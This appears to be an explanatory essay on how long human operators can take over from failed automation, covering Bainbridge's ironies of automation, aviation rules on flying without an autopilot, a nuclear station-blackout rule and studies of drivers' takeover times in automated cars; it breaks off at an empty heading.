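# How long human operators can work without automation, and what this means for autonomy

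## What does it mean for an operator to manage without the machine?

Operators of aircraft, ships, power stations, weapons and cars share their work with automation. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) describe automation as machines doing tasks that people do not want to do, or cannot do as accurately or reliably. Much of the time, operators exercise supervisory control, which means they watch the process and intervene when needed instead of doing the task themselves. If the automation fails, the operator usually becomes the fallback, the person or device that takes over. Unaided performance is doing a task without the automation that normally does it or helps with it. Airlines, armed forces, carmakers and their regulators count on unaided performance when they name a person as the backup, and whether they can do so depends largely on time.

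United Airlines flight UA169, a Boeing 767, was about three hours out of Venice on its way to Newark when its autopilot and autothrottle (which manages engine power) disengaged together over the open Atlantic. According to AeroCorner's *A 25-Year-Old United 767 Loses Autopilot Over the Atlantic*, a trade-site account that relies on the aviation outlet AirLive, the crew declared an urgency, flew the aircraft by hand towards land and diverted to Dublin. Both systems reportedly came back before the landing, and nobody was hurt.

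An aircraft can be far from land when something goes wrong. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A330-941N registered F-HHUG* (2024), a report by the French air accident investigators, describes an airliner that was about 1,200 nautical miles from both Martinique and the Azores when its captain's condition worsened. The co-pilot decided to divert at 02:50 and landed at 04:35. The autopilot was not the problem on that flight. If it had failed when she decided to divert, she would have had to fly by hand for an hour and three quarters without a second pilot.

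When an autopilot disconnects two hours from an airport, there are three questions about time, and a crew can do well on one and badly on another.

A handover is the passing of control from machine to person. Takeover time runs from the alert or failure to the person's first effective control action, so a pilot who takes the controls within a second or two has not completed the takeover if the aircraft does not settle. On a Boeing 787 flying from Lagos to Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the autopilot disconnected and the crew took manual control. The aircraft's altitude began to wander at once, and 17 seconds after the disconnection the stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, went off. The disturbed flight lasted 12 minutes and injured 16 people, one of them seriously, according to Reuters' *United jet suffered navigation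 parts failure before jolts injured passengers*.

The required unaided time is how long the operator must work without the automation until it comes back, help arrives or the operator reaches a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the task can stop without serious danger. A car is in one when parked off the road, while an airliner over the ocean must reach a runway. Endurance is how long a person can keep unaided performance above an acceptable standard in one episode. The operator can serve as a backup only if their endurance is at least as long as the required unaided time.

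The retention interval is the time since an operator last practised a skill, and skill decay is the loss of that skill through lack of use. Some regulators set a practice floor, the minimum recent practice an operator must have. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites the American rule that an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. A pilot could meet that rule without ever having held the aircraft level by hand at 34,000 feet, which the crew of UA169 had to do.

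### Four ways in which automation lets go

The simplest case is an announced failure, such as when the autopilot disconnects, a warning sounds, and the pilot knows roughly what has happened. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025), a guidance article for flight crews, covers any failure or unintended disconnection of an engaged autopilot.

In a silent failure the system gives no such notice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller keeps the level in a leaking tank steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level gauge reads normally until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge advised designers that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In such a case the takeover clock starts at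 the failure, so it includes the time before anyone notices. Gan and Gan give a software example in which a program can compile even though the security scanner has failed to analyse it, and production continues without the security check.

When automation partly fails, the operator still has some of its functions. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, recorded a case in which an airliner cruising on instruments at 37,000 feet lost its autopilot, autothrottle and flight directors (the cues that show a pilot where to steer) at once. The flight management computers still ran, but the crew had to step through the waypoints by hand and work out time and fuel themselves. They could see their groundspeed but had no figure for wind or temperature. A Virgin Atlantic crew seems to have faced a similar mixture over the Atlantic. AeroInside's *Virgin Atlantic A339 over Atlantic on Dec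 17th 2024, multiple system failures* (2024) relays a radio listener's unofficial account of an A330 with its autopilot off and its flight controls in a reduced mode. In such cases the operator has to find out what still works before deciding what to do by hand. Automation can also start to fail well before the operator has to take over. On the Lagos flight, one inertial reference unit, which supplies attitude and navigation data, failed about an hour and five minutes before the upset, and the second failed some 55 minutes after the first. The autopilot disconnected only after both had failed.

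Sometimes the system meets a situation it was never built for, even though nothing has broken. Gan and Gan imagine a software change that puts part of the work outside the range in which the automated checker has been validated. Special conditions, meaning circumstances outside normal operation such as jamming, battle damage, severe weather or loss of power or communications, often have this effect. To the operator, it can look just like a silent failure, because the machine keeps working normally at the wrong task. It is also the hardest case to rehearse. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault and written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so training has to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

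### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more pointedly as a solution that increases the problem.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of operating problems. The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person, so they can be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them. In practice, the operator is left to monitor the automatic system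 and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the finer points of how much to adjust and when. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may therefore perform like a beginner, waiting for feedback after each adjustment and struggling to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own misjudged correction. He probably took over because the plant was behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

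Diagnostic skill also declines without practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only through use and feedback, for which classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also have to monitor the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. The system therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice if they fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and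 uses more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Automation thus gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan have since reached a similar result with an economic model in which an organisation uses an automated checker and decides how much human practice to pay for. With the most informative checker, the organisation keeps up no routine practice. It detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it detects 86.8 and 75.0 percent respectively. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real workforce. Still,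 the decision makers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the result does not depend on carelessness.

Parts of Bainbridge's argument need no experiment. If designers automate all they can, people get the remaining tasks. If the machine does a task, the operator gets less practice at it on the job unless somebody arranges it. A person who is slower than the computer cannot repeat all its decisions in time. Her other claims need evidence, and her short paper supports them unevenly. The plant studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They do not show that an expert who stops practising declines to the level of a beginner, or whether the decline takes weeks or years. The half-hour limit comes from tasks on which hardly anything happened, whereas a pilot talks to controllers and checks the fuel. Logic alone also does not establish that the leftover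 tasks are harder than those the machine took. On the central claim, Gan and Gan point to studies of doctors performing colonoscopies and of airline pilots, in which people did worse without the machine after working with it routinely, but they add that none of those studies establishes that lost practice was the cause.

Bainbridge proposed remedies that depend on how much time a failure allows, rather than concluding that engineers should give up automating. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight needs to be stabilised instead. Manual shutdown is workable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,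 she thought that nobody should build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without having to think, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

### Losing the skill and losing the picture

Bainbridge also described a problem distinct from skill decay. An operator who is running a process keeps in his head the results of his predictions and decisions about it, including what he plans to do next, rather than a list of raw readings. She called this working storage. It takes time to build, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. That was a habit in process plants, not a measured minimum, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a cockpit or a car. An operator who has only been monitoring may not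 have this working storage when an alarm sounds. He is then "out of the loop", meaning that he has stopped following what the system is doing and so is slow to understand and correct it.

An operator can be unprepared to take over because he is out of the loop and doesn't know what the system is doing, or because he is out of practice at controlling it. A pilot fresh from simulator training can have the first problem, and more simulator hours will not tell him what the autopilot was compensating for when it disconnected. He needs better displays, an earlier warning, a few minutes before he must act, or some part in the task all along. A pilot who has followed every instrument since take-off can still have the second problem, and he needs practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour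 of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a high-fidelity one. A fair test of which problem an operator has is to give him time and a full briefing before the handover. If he still performs poorly, missing information was not the only problem.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same distinction for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. They say developers should provide interfaces that help a supervisor regain awareness of the situation, and organisations that use agents should have routines that preserve skill in the underlying work. Gan and Gan identify another problem, automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it in the research Gan and Gan cite.

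Automation does not always weaken the operator's grasp of the situation. Bainbridge cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. They reported more planning in emergencies with the aircraft itself, probably because the autopilot freed them to think. A crew that loses the autopilot during another emergency also loses that spare attention.

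### Who is the fallback in a car

The levels of driving automation are the best-known attempt to specify who takes over. SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback.

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
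| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, with help in either steering or speed | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; driver supervises | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional | System | Driver, on request |
| 4, high | System, within set conditions | System |
| 5, full | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

At Level 2 the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry summary, so the driver is responsible for handling failures the system doesn't announce. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the person is out of the loop by design until the system issues a request to intervene. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an earlier summary of the levels, defines this request as a notification to begin or resume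 driving promptly. The 2021 revision does allow for some automated fallback at Level 3, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

The levels assign duties but do not measure the ability to perform them. SAE International states that a "role" is what the design expects of a person, not necessarily what the person does. For example, a driver who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The person assigned as a car's fallback can therefore be unable to take over. Measuring how quickly drivers respond requires experiments.

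Few drivers have Level 3 today. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. It attributes these decisions to cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the manufacturer's liability while the system drives, not to doubts about the driver as a backup. The same companies are turning to advanced Level 2 systems, some hands-free, in which the driver remains responsible throughout.

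## How long must the operator be able to carry on alone?

SAE International's levels assign a fallback to every car, but they don't specify how long a person acting as the fallback must keep driving. No single figure would be right, because the time needed depends more on the road than on the driver. A driver beside an empty hard shoulder can park within a minute of losing the automation, but in a long tunnel the same driver has to carry on to the far end.

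If R is the time from the takeover until the automation comes back, H the time until help or relief arrives, and S the time until the operator reaches a safe state, the required unaided time is the shortest of the three:

T = min(R, H, S)

None of these quantities measures the operator's ability. A tired crew that can fly well by hand for only an hour is as far from Dublin as a fresh crew at the same point over the Atlantic. Operators can still influence the time through their decisions. A captain may choose a nearer airport, and an engineer who finds the fault quickly shortens R.

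An episode may end because of an event that nobody could have planned on. On flight UA169, R turned out shorter than S, but the crew could not have known this in advance and had to be ready to fly by hand all the way to Dublin. A planner should therefore include in the minimum only events that the operator can count on.

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, similarly distinguish between the situation and the person. They call the time from a triggering event to the resulting hazard the "available operational time window", and the time the operator takes to prevent the hazard the "time on procedure". Their method deals with interventions that take seconds, in which the operator must finish before the window closes, whereas an operator working unaided must last until the episode ends. In both settings, the two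 times vary from one occasion to the next. They want designers to establish the minimum, most common and maximum window for each hazard, and to accept a procedure only if operators finish too late in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. By that standard, it isn't enough for a crew's endurance to match the average required unaided time, because many episodes will last longer.

### Four worked cases

The figures in this table come from simple arithmetic with assumed speeds and distances. They are orders of magnitude and not measurements.

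| Task | What ends the episode | Reasoning | Required unaided time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | The car is parked off the road | Braking gently (2 m/s²) from 30 m/s takes 15 seconds, plus time to change lanes. With no shoulder, an exit 10 km away is 6 minutes off at 100 km/h. | About a minute with a shoulder, up to about ten minutes without |
| Airliner over an ocean | The aircraft lands | An airport 1,200 nautical miles away is 2.5 hours off at 480 knots. | One to three hours |
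| Ship in a strait | The ship reaches open water or an anchorage | An anchorage 3 nautical miles away is 15 minutes off at 12 knots. A 30-mile passage takes 2.5 hours. | A quarter of an hour to several hours |
| Air defence unit under attack | The attack stops, another unit takes over or the system is working again | An aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers 60 km in 200 seconds, but more may follow. | Minutes for one engagement, hours for a raid, days for repeated raids without relief |

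A driver needs to carry on alone only briefly, because a car can stop safely almost anywhere out of traffic. Stopping in a live lane is not safe, so a blocked shoulder can extend the drive from one minute to ten. The driver may prefer to drive home by hand for two hours, but the failure does not require it. The ten-second rule for automated cars concerns the handover, which comes before this period of manual driving.

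For the airliner, the time depends on the wind as well as the distance. A 100-knot headwind would cut the groundspeed in the example from 480 to 380 knots and lengthen the flight to about three hours and ten minutes. The diversion that the A330 co-pilot flew after her captain fell ill is well within the range. The descent and landing also come last, when a crew without an autopilot has been flying by hand the longest.

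The ship in the example has lost its automatic steering and electronic navigation, but its rudder and engine still work. If the rudder jammed, the crew couldn't steer by hand either. Stopping in a strait is a poor option because a two-knot current carries a drifting ship one nautical mile in half an hour, which may be enough to put it aground or across the path of oncoming traffic. A pilot or a tug might reach the ship before it clears the strait, but the crew can plan on that only if the port has one to send.

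An air defence crew cannot stop safely during an attack the way a driver can pull onto the hard shoulder. If the crew stops work, the attacker can hit whatever it was protecting. A fresh crew can relieve the one on duty, but if the automation is still down, the unit is still working without it. With three crews taking equal turns around the clock, each person needs to last eight hours at a stretch, while the unit must be able to go on for as long as the attacks and the fault both continue.

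The longest of these durations is more than a thousand times the shortest, so the claim that a person can take over is incomplete for any system unless it specifies for how long.

### Taking off without an autopilot

Aviation regulators have had to decide how long a crew may fly by hand, because autopilots break and airlines want to keep flying until a mechanic can repair the autopilot. Their decision is in the minimum equipment list, which sets out which items on an aircraft may be out of order at departure and on what conditions. The manufacturer draws up a master list for each aircraft type, and the regulator approves it. Each airline bases its own list on the master and may make it stricter but not more lenient.

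EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes guidance on what these master lists should contain. Under this guidance, a commercial aircraft may fly with no working autopilot, but the airline has less time for repairs than if one still worked, and it must meet more conditions. The airline must deactivate the faulty autopilot so that it cannot engage in flight, and the planned operation must not require an autopilot. A pilot flying alone must keep to visual flight rules, which means seeing where the aircraft is going instead of relying on instruments. The airline must also have considered the extra work for the crew.

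In its guidance, EASA tells manufacturers to make the workload condition specific in the master list, for example by giving the number of flights and the duration of each leg. This may result in a limit on flight time. EASA therefore recognises that a crew can fly by hand for only a limited time, but it leaves the figure to the list for each aircraft type, and there is no general European limit such as two or four hours.

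EASA defines the repair categories in a companion specification for simpler aircraft. A commercial aircraft with no working autopilot must be repaired within three calendar days, not counting the day the fault was found. A failed spare autopilot must be repaired within ten. The authority may let an operator extend either period once. An aircraft that flew four two-hour legs a day could spend 24 hours in the air without an autopilot over three days, although several crews might share the work. The repair deadline limits how long the aircraft flies without an autopilot, but only a limit on the length of the leg or the number of flights protects a particular crew.

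The same specification requires the crew of a commercial flight to accept the inoperative items before departure, so the pilots can refuse a long night leg in bad weather even if the list permits it. The specification covers simpler aircraft, so it does not by itself establish the rule for a large airliner.

If an autopilot has lost only some of its functions, EASA allows the aircraft to fly as long as heading mode and altitude hold still work. During cruise, these two functions continuously make the small corrections that a pilot would otherwise have to make for hours.

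A crew that accepts an aircraft without a working autopilot is better prepared than one whose autopilot fails halfway across an ocean. The first crew knows about the fault, has agreed to the route and has flown by hand since take-off, so it is already following what the aircraft is doing. Under EASA's guidance, the list should also specify restrictions for flights that need special approval, including those that go far from any diversion airport. These rules can keep an aircraft with a broken autopilot off an ocean route, but an autopilot can still fail during a crossing, so the longest spells of hand flying are likely to be unplanned.

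### Holding altitude in crowded airspace

A crew flying by hand at cruising altitude also has to consider the aircraft above and below. The US aviation regulator's circular *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (FAA, 2019) describes the airspace between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers began using this spacing over the North Atlantic in March 1997, and it has since spread worldwide. UA169 was in this airspace when its autopilot disconnected.

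An aircraft flying there needs at least one automatic system that keeps it within 65 feet of its chosen altitude, according to the copy of the US regulation on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site. This limit helps to preserve the vertical distance between aircraft. If two aircraft 1,000 feet apart each stray 65 feet towards the other, 870 feet remain between them, ignoring altimeter error. If each strays 200 feet, only 600 feet remain. The FAA tells pilots to inform the controller when turbulence causes deviations of about 200 feet. A good pilot may be able to hold an altitude closely for some minutes, but in cruise the pilot would have to do it for hours while also navigating and using the radio.

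If the automatic altitude control fails in flight, the crew keeps to its assigned level as well as it can, watches for other aircraft and switches on the exterior lights. The pilot reports "Unable RVSM due equipment" (reduced vertical separation minimum) and normally asks to leave RVSM airspace. The controller then provides 2,000 feet of vertical separation, or enough horizontal separation, and clears the aircraft to leave unless there is an operational reason not to. A crew far from land might need that exception, because a jet burns more fuel at lower altitudes.

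This procedure splits the time the crew must fly unaided into two parts. The crew must hold its altitude precisely only until the controller has made room, then flies by hand with a wider margin for the rest of the way. A task can sometimes be made easier sooner than it can be ended, so a planner who cannot shorten a three-hour flight may still be able to shorten the part that demands the most skill.

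### An autopilot in place of a second pilot

US rules sometimes let small commercial operators use an autopilot in place of a second pilot. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an aircraft carrying passengers under instrument flight rules, which pilots use in cloud and poor visibility, normally needs a second pilot. The operator may fly without one if its authorisation permits this and the aircraft has a working, approved autopilot that can keep it flying and manoeuvre it about all three axes. The operator must also satisfy the FAA that such flights are safe. FAA (2015) explained to its inspectors that this is an ordinary option, not a special waiver. The option was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operations* in July 2026.

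The exception does not apply to aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, to aircraft whose flight manual calls for two pilots, or to Category II operations, which are instrument approaches in low visibility. On scheduled commuter flights, the lone pilot must have at least 100 hours in command of that make and model. This requirement counts total experience and does not set a minimum amount of practice.

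An autopilot can take over the steady work of flying while the pilot reads a chart or talks to a controller. It cannot detect that the pilot has misread the chart, and it may fail when the pilot most needs help. If it fails in cloud, the pilot has to fly, read charts and talk to controllers alone. The regulation does not specify how long the pilot must be able to do this, although the FAA can attach conditions to an operator's authorisation.

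The distance to a usable airport gives a rough estimate of the time. A light aircraft flying at 150 knots takes 20 minutes to reach an airport 50 nautical miles away, plus some minutes for the approach. The task becomes easier if the pilot reaches clear air before then. If fog has closed the nearest airports, the pilot may need an hour or more. When the autopilot has failed before departure, EASA's guidance keeps a lone commercial pilot out of cloud and may also restrict the flight to daylight and good visibility. The American exception also depends on a working autopilot, so both regulators try to keep a flight from starting if one person would have to fly on instruments unaided. Neither rule is evidence that a lone pilot can do so for 20 minutes or an hour if the autopilot fails during the flight.

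### A nuclear plant's specified duration

American nuclear regulators address a similar problem more openly. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) definition, a station blackout begins when a plant loses its outside power supply, the reactor shuts down and the plant's own emergency generators are unavailable. The fuel goes on producing heat after the shutdown, and many of the systems that remove this heat need alternating current. The commission took up the issue after numerous reports of emergency diesel generators failing to start or keep running, according to the NRC's *Item A-44*.

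The resulting rule dates from 1988. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of all alternating current power*, each plant of the common light-water type must be able to withstand a blackout "for a specified duration" and recover from it. Four factors determine the duration:

- how many emergency power sources the plant has in reserve
- how reliable they are
- how often the plant can expect to lose outside power
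- how long it will probably take to restore outside power

The last factor is an estimate of R in the formula for required unaided time. The other three concern how likely a blackout is, so a plant with poor generators on an unreliable grid has to prepare for a longer blackout. The rule sets no universal number of hours. An applicant for an operating licence proposes a duration, justifies it by the four factors and describes the procedures its staff will follow. The commission then assesses whether the duration is adequate.

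The plant must also show, through a "coping analysis", that its batteries, cooling water and other support systems have enough capacity to keep the core cooled and the containment sound for that long. A plant may instead rely on an alternative source of power, but it must test how long that source takes to start and connect. The plant needs no coping analysis if the source has enough capacity and tests show that it can supply the shutdown equipment within 10 minutes of the start of the blackout.

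The rule is an imperfect model for a human backup because it is mainly about the capacity of equipment, and an engineer can calculate how long a battery will last far more accurately than how long a pilot will. But a plant's licence file contains a duration, the reasons for it and an analysis of whether the plant can cope for that long. An airline or an armed force could keep the same three things for each task it expects people to do by hand, with a trial of real crews in place of the coping analysis. The aviation rules contain parts of this. EASA asks for limits based on workload and the FAA has a procedure for leaving crowded airspace, but neither requires a crew to show that it can fly by hand for as long as its longest route might demand.

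### When nothing ends the episode

A specified duration may be too short if the assumption about what will end it is wrong. The nuclear rule uses the "probable" time to restore outside power, but some outages will last longer. The NRC warns that if a blackout outlasts the systems that can remove heat without alternating current, the core could be damaged and the containment could fail. The commission also noted that the rule assumed a blackout at only one reactor on a site with several. A flood or an earthquake can affect several reactors at once, and the staff and spare equipment that would have come from a neighboring reactor may then be needed there. The commission began to consider amending its requirements in March 2012, when it published *Station Blackout* (2012).

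Every row of the table above has the same weakness, because a single event can delay repair, relief and reaching a safe state together. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of taking more than four hours. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A planner might accept that risk and train crews to carry on alone for four hours. But if one storm can close the airports, ground the relief crew and cut off the repair team, the chance can be as high as one in ten, a hundred times the planner's figure, even if each separate estimate is accurate.

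A widespread outage creates this kind of dependence even if nobody intended it. A single stranded ship can call a tug, but if every ship in the strait loses satellite navigation at once, there will not be enough tugs or pilots for all of them. If software shared by thousands of cars fails, the stopped cars could fill the hard shoulder that each driver was expecting to use.

In war, an enemy causes the outage on purpose. Jamming can continue for as long as the jammer survives, so the time to restore the automation may have no known upper limit. The enemy can also attack the repair team and the road the relief crew would use, and will try to do so when the defenders are busiest. Past repair times are a poor guide because they come from faults that nobody was trying to prolong.

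Planners can allow for this by deciding beforehand what the operator should do when the specified time runs out. A ship's master can choose anchorages before entering the strait, and a commander can keep a crew in reserve or decide which targets to stop defending first. If a unit has no reserve and nowhere to withdraw to, nobody can calculate how long it must be able to work unaided. It can defend without automation only as long as its crew can keep working.

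## How quickly can a driver take over from an automated car?

A driver who can park within a minute doesn't need to drive for long, but they first have to take over from the automation. In experiments, most drivers who are awake make their first control input within about two to six seconds of an alert to take over, while the slowest need more than ten seconds. After the first input, steering can take another half a minute to settle.

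### From the alert to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h, covering about 30 metres every second, while the driver reads a message on a phone. The lane markings end ahead, so the car sounds an alert. The driver looks up, puts the phone down, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, and decide whether to brake, change lane or stay in the lane. Then they act, and keep correcting until the car is steady.

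*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers time this sequence. They can record when the driver's gaze first moves, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button. Takeover time ends at the intervention. In many experiments, an intervention counts once the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

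A two-degree turn shows that the driver has responded, but not whether the response was right. The steps overlap, so a driver can brake when the alert sounds, before checking whether a lorry is close behind. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard.

Even a driver who chooses the right action has to find out how much to steer. They turn the wheel, watch what happens and correct, much like Bainbridge's plant operators who had only been monitoring. The automation may also have been correcting for a fault in the car without the driver noticing. If it was steering slightly left to make up for a soft tyre, the car will pull to the right when the driver takes over and holds the wheel straight.

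### How long the first response takes

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and obtained 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some individuals will have fallen outside that range. In one of the quickest experiments, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

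The table gives the average differences that the researchers found when they compared conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Driver is holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 s slower |
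| Driver is doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver can anticipate the alert | 0.54 s faster |
| Car gives an alert, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect across the studies, even though several compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by driving more cautiously.

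Drivers who are given more time to take over do so more slowly because they use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. A high average takeover time can therefore be a sign of careful handovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a systematic review, cites the same pattern of slower but better takeovers when drivers have more time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise carmakers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. They prefer longer-range sensors, which give drivers more notice.

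Most experiments put the driver in an urgent situation, such as a crashed car blocking the lane. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers with no emergency, like those a driver would make before leaving a motorway. In their simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway. Every 30 to 45 seconds a recorded voice asked the driver to resume control or said that automation was available, so each drive included about 12 takeovers. The researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe. In one drive they watched the road and the system, and in another they read.

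When drivers were watching, their median takeover time was 4.56 seconds, and times ranged from about two seconds to 25.75 seconds. When they were reading, the median was 6.06 seconds, and times ranged from about three seconds to 20.99 seconds. Nobody had asked the drivers to hurry, so the slow responses do not show how quickly they could have acted.

However, urgency can only speed drivers up so much. In their review of earlier work, Eriksson and Stanton describe an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers had either 2 or 30 seconds' notice. With 30 seconds, drivers took an average of 8.7 seconds in one handover and 6.8 in another. With 2 seconds, they took 4.3 seconds on average, more than twice the time they had.

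### The same test on a real motorway

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) repeated the watching condition on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, and an iPad beside the instruments gave the same requests as the simulator.

| | Simulator, watching | Simulator, reading | Motorway, watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 26 | 12 |
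| Fastest response | 1.97 s | 3.17 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 6.06 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest response | 25.75 s | 20.99 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took over about a second and a half sooner on the road than in the simulator. Real danger may be one reason, but the two tests also differed in other ways. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, whereas in the Tesla they could touch the brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The motorway drivers had taken extra training for insurance and had used driver assistance before. A safety driver sat beside them, ready to prompt them.

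Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are good at showing relative effects, such as which condition is slower, because simulator and motorway times were strongly correlated. But they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two sorted lists tend to rise together, so the correlation shows that the distributions have a similar shape but is only weak evidence that simulators can predict what a particular driver will do. It also doesn't explain the gap of a second and a half.

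Professional test drivers can be much faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to failures of its prototype cars, over 272 events on public roads. Watching for failures was their job, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

### How long the steering takes to settle

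In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied what happens after the automation switches off. Participants drove an 88-kilometre motorway route in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, with the automation set to 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes, and in another it did so when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Either way, the driver had control for a minute before the automation could come back on.

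For the first ten seconds or so after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections and the car wandered little in its lane. The researchers interpret this as a delay before drivers really took over. Both the corrections and the wandering then rose sharply, and settled after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

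The researchers suggest that about 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time", a phrase from the US road safety regulator's description of such cars. This is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds because it lasts until driving becomes stable, not just until the driver first acts. The drivers also were not asked in advance to take over, which may have lengthened the initial delay.

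The 40-second figure needs some caution. The paper reports that 46 people took part, 12 had missing data, and the results cover 37, but 46 minus 12 is 34. The statistics for how steering and gaze changed over time imply that those analyses used only about 20 to 26 people. Drivers in the six-minute condition could predict the handover and were not necessarily looking away when it came, so the comparison between the two drives cannot separate these two effects.

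Unsettled steering is not necessarily dangerous. Once the drivers had settled, their lane position typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane has almost 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A driver could get through those 40 seconds without trouble on an empty, gently curving motorway. But at 70 mph the car travels about 1.25 kilometres in that time, and the driver may meet a merging lorry or a queue before being ready for it.

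### Why the slow drivers matter

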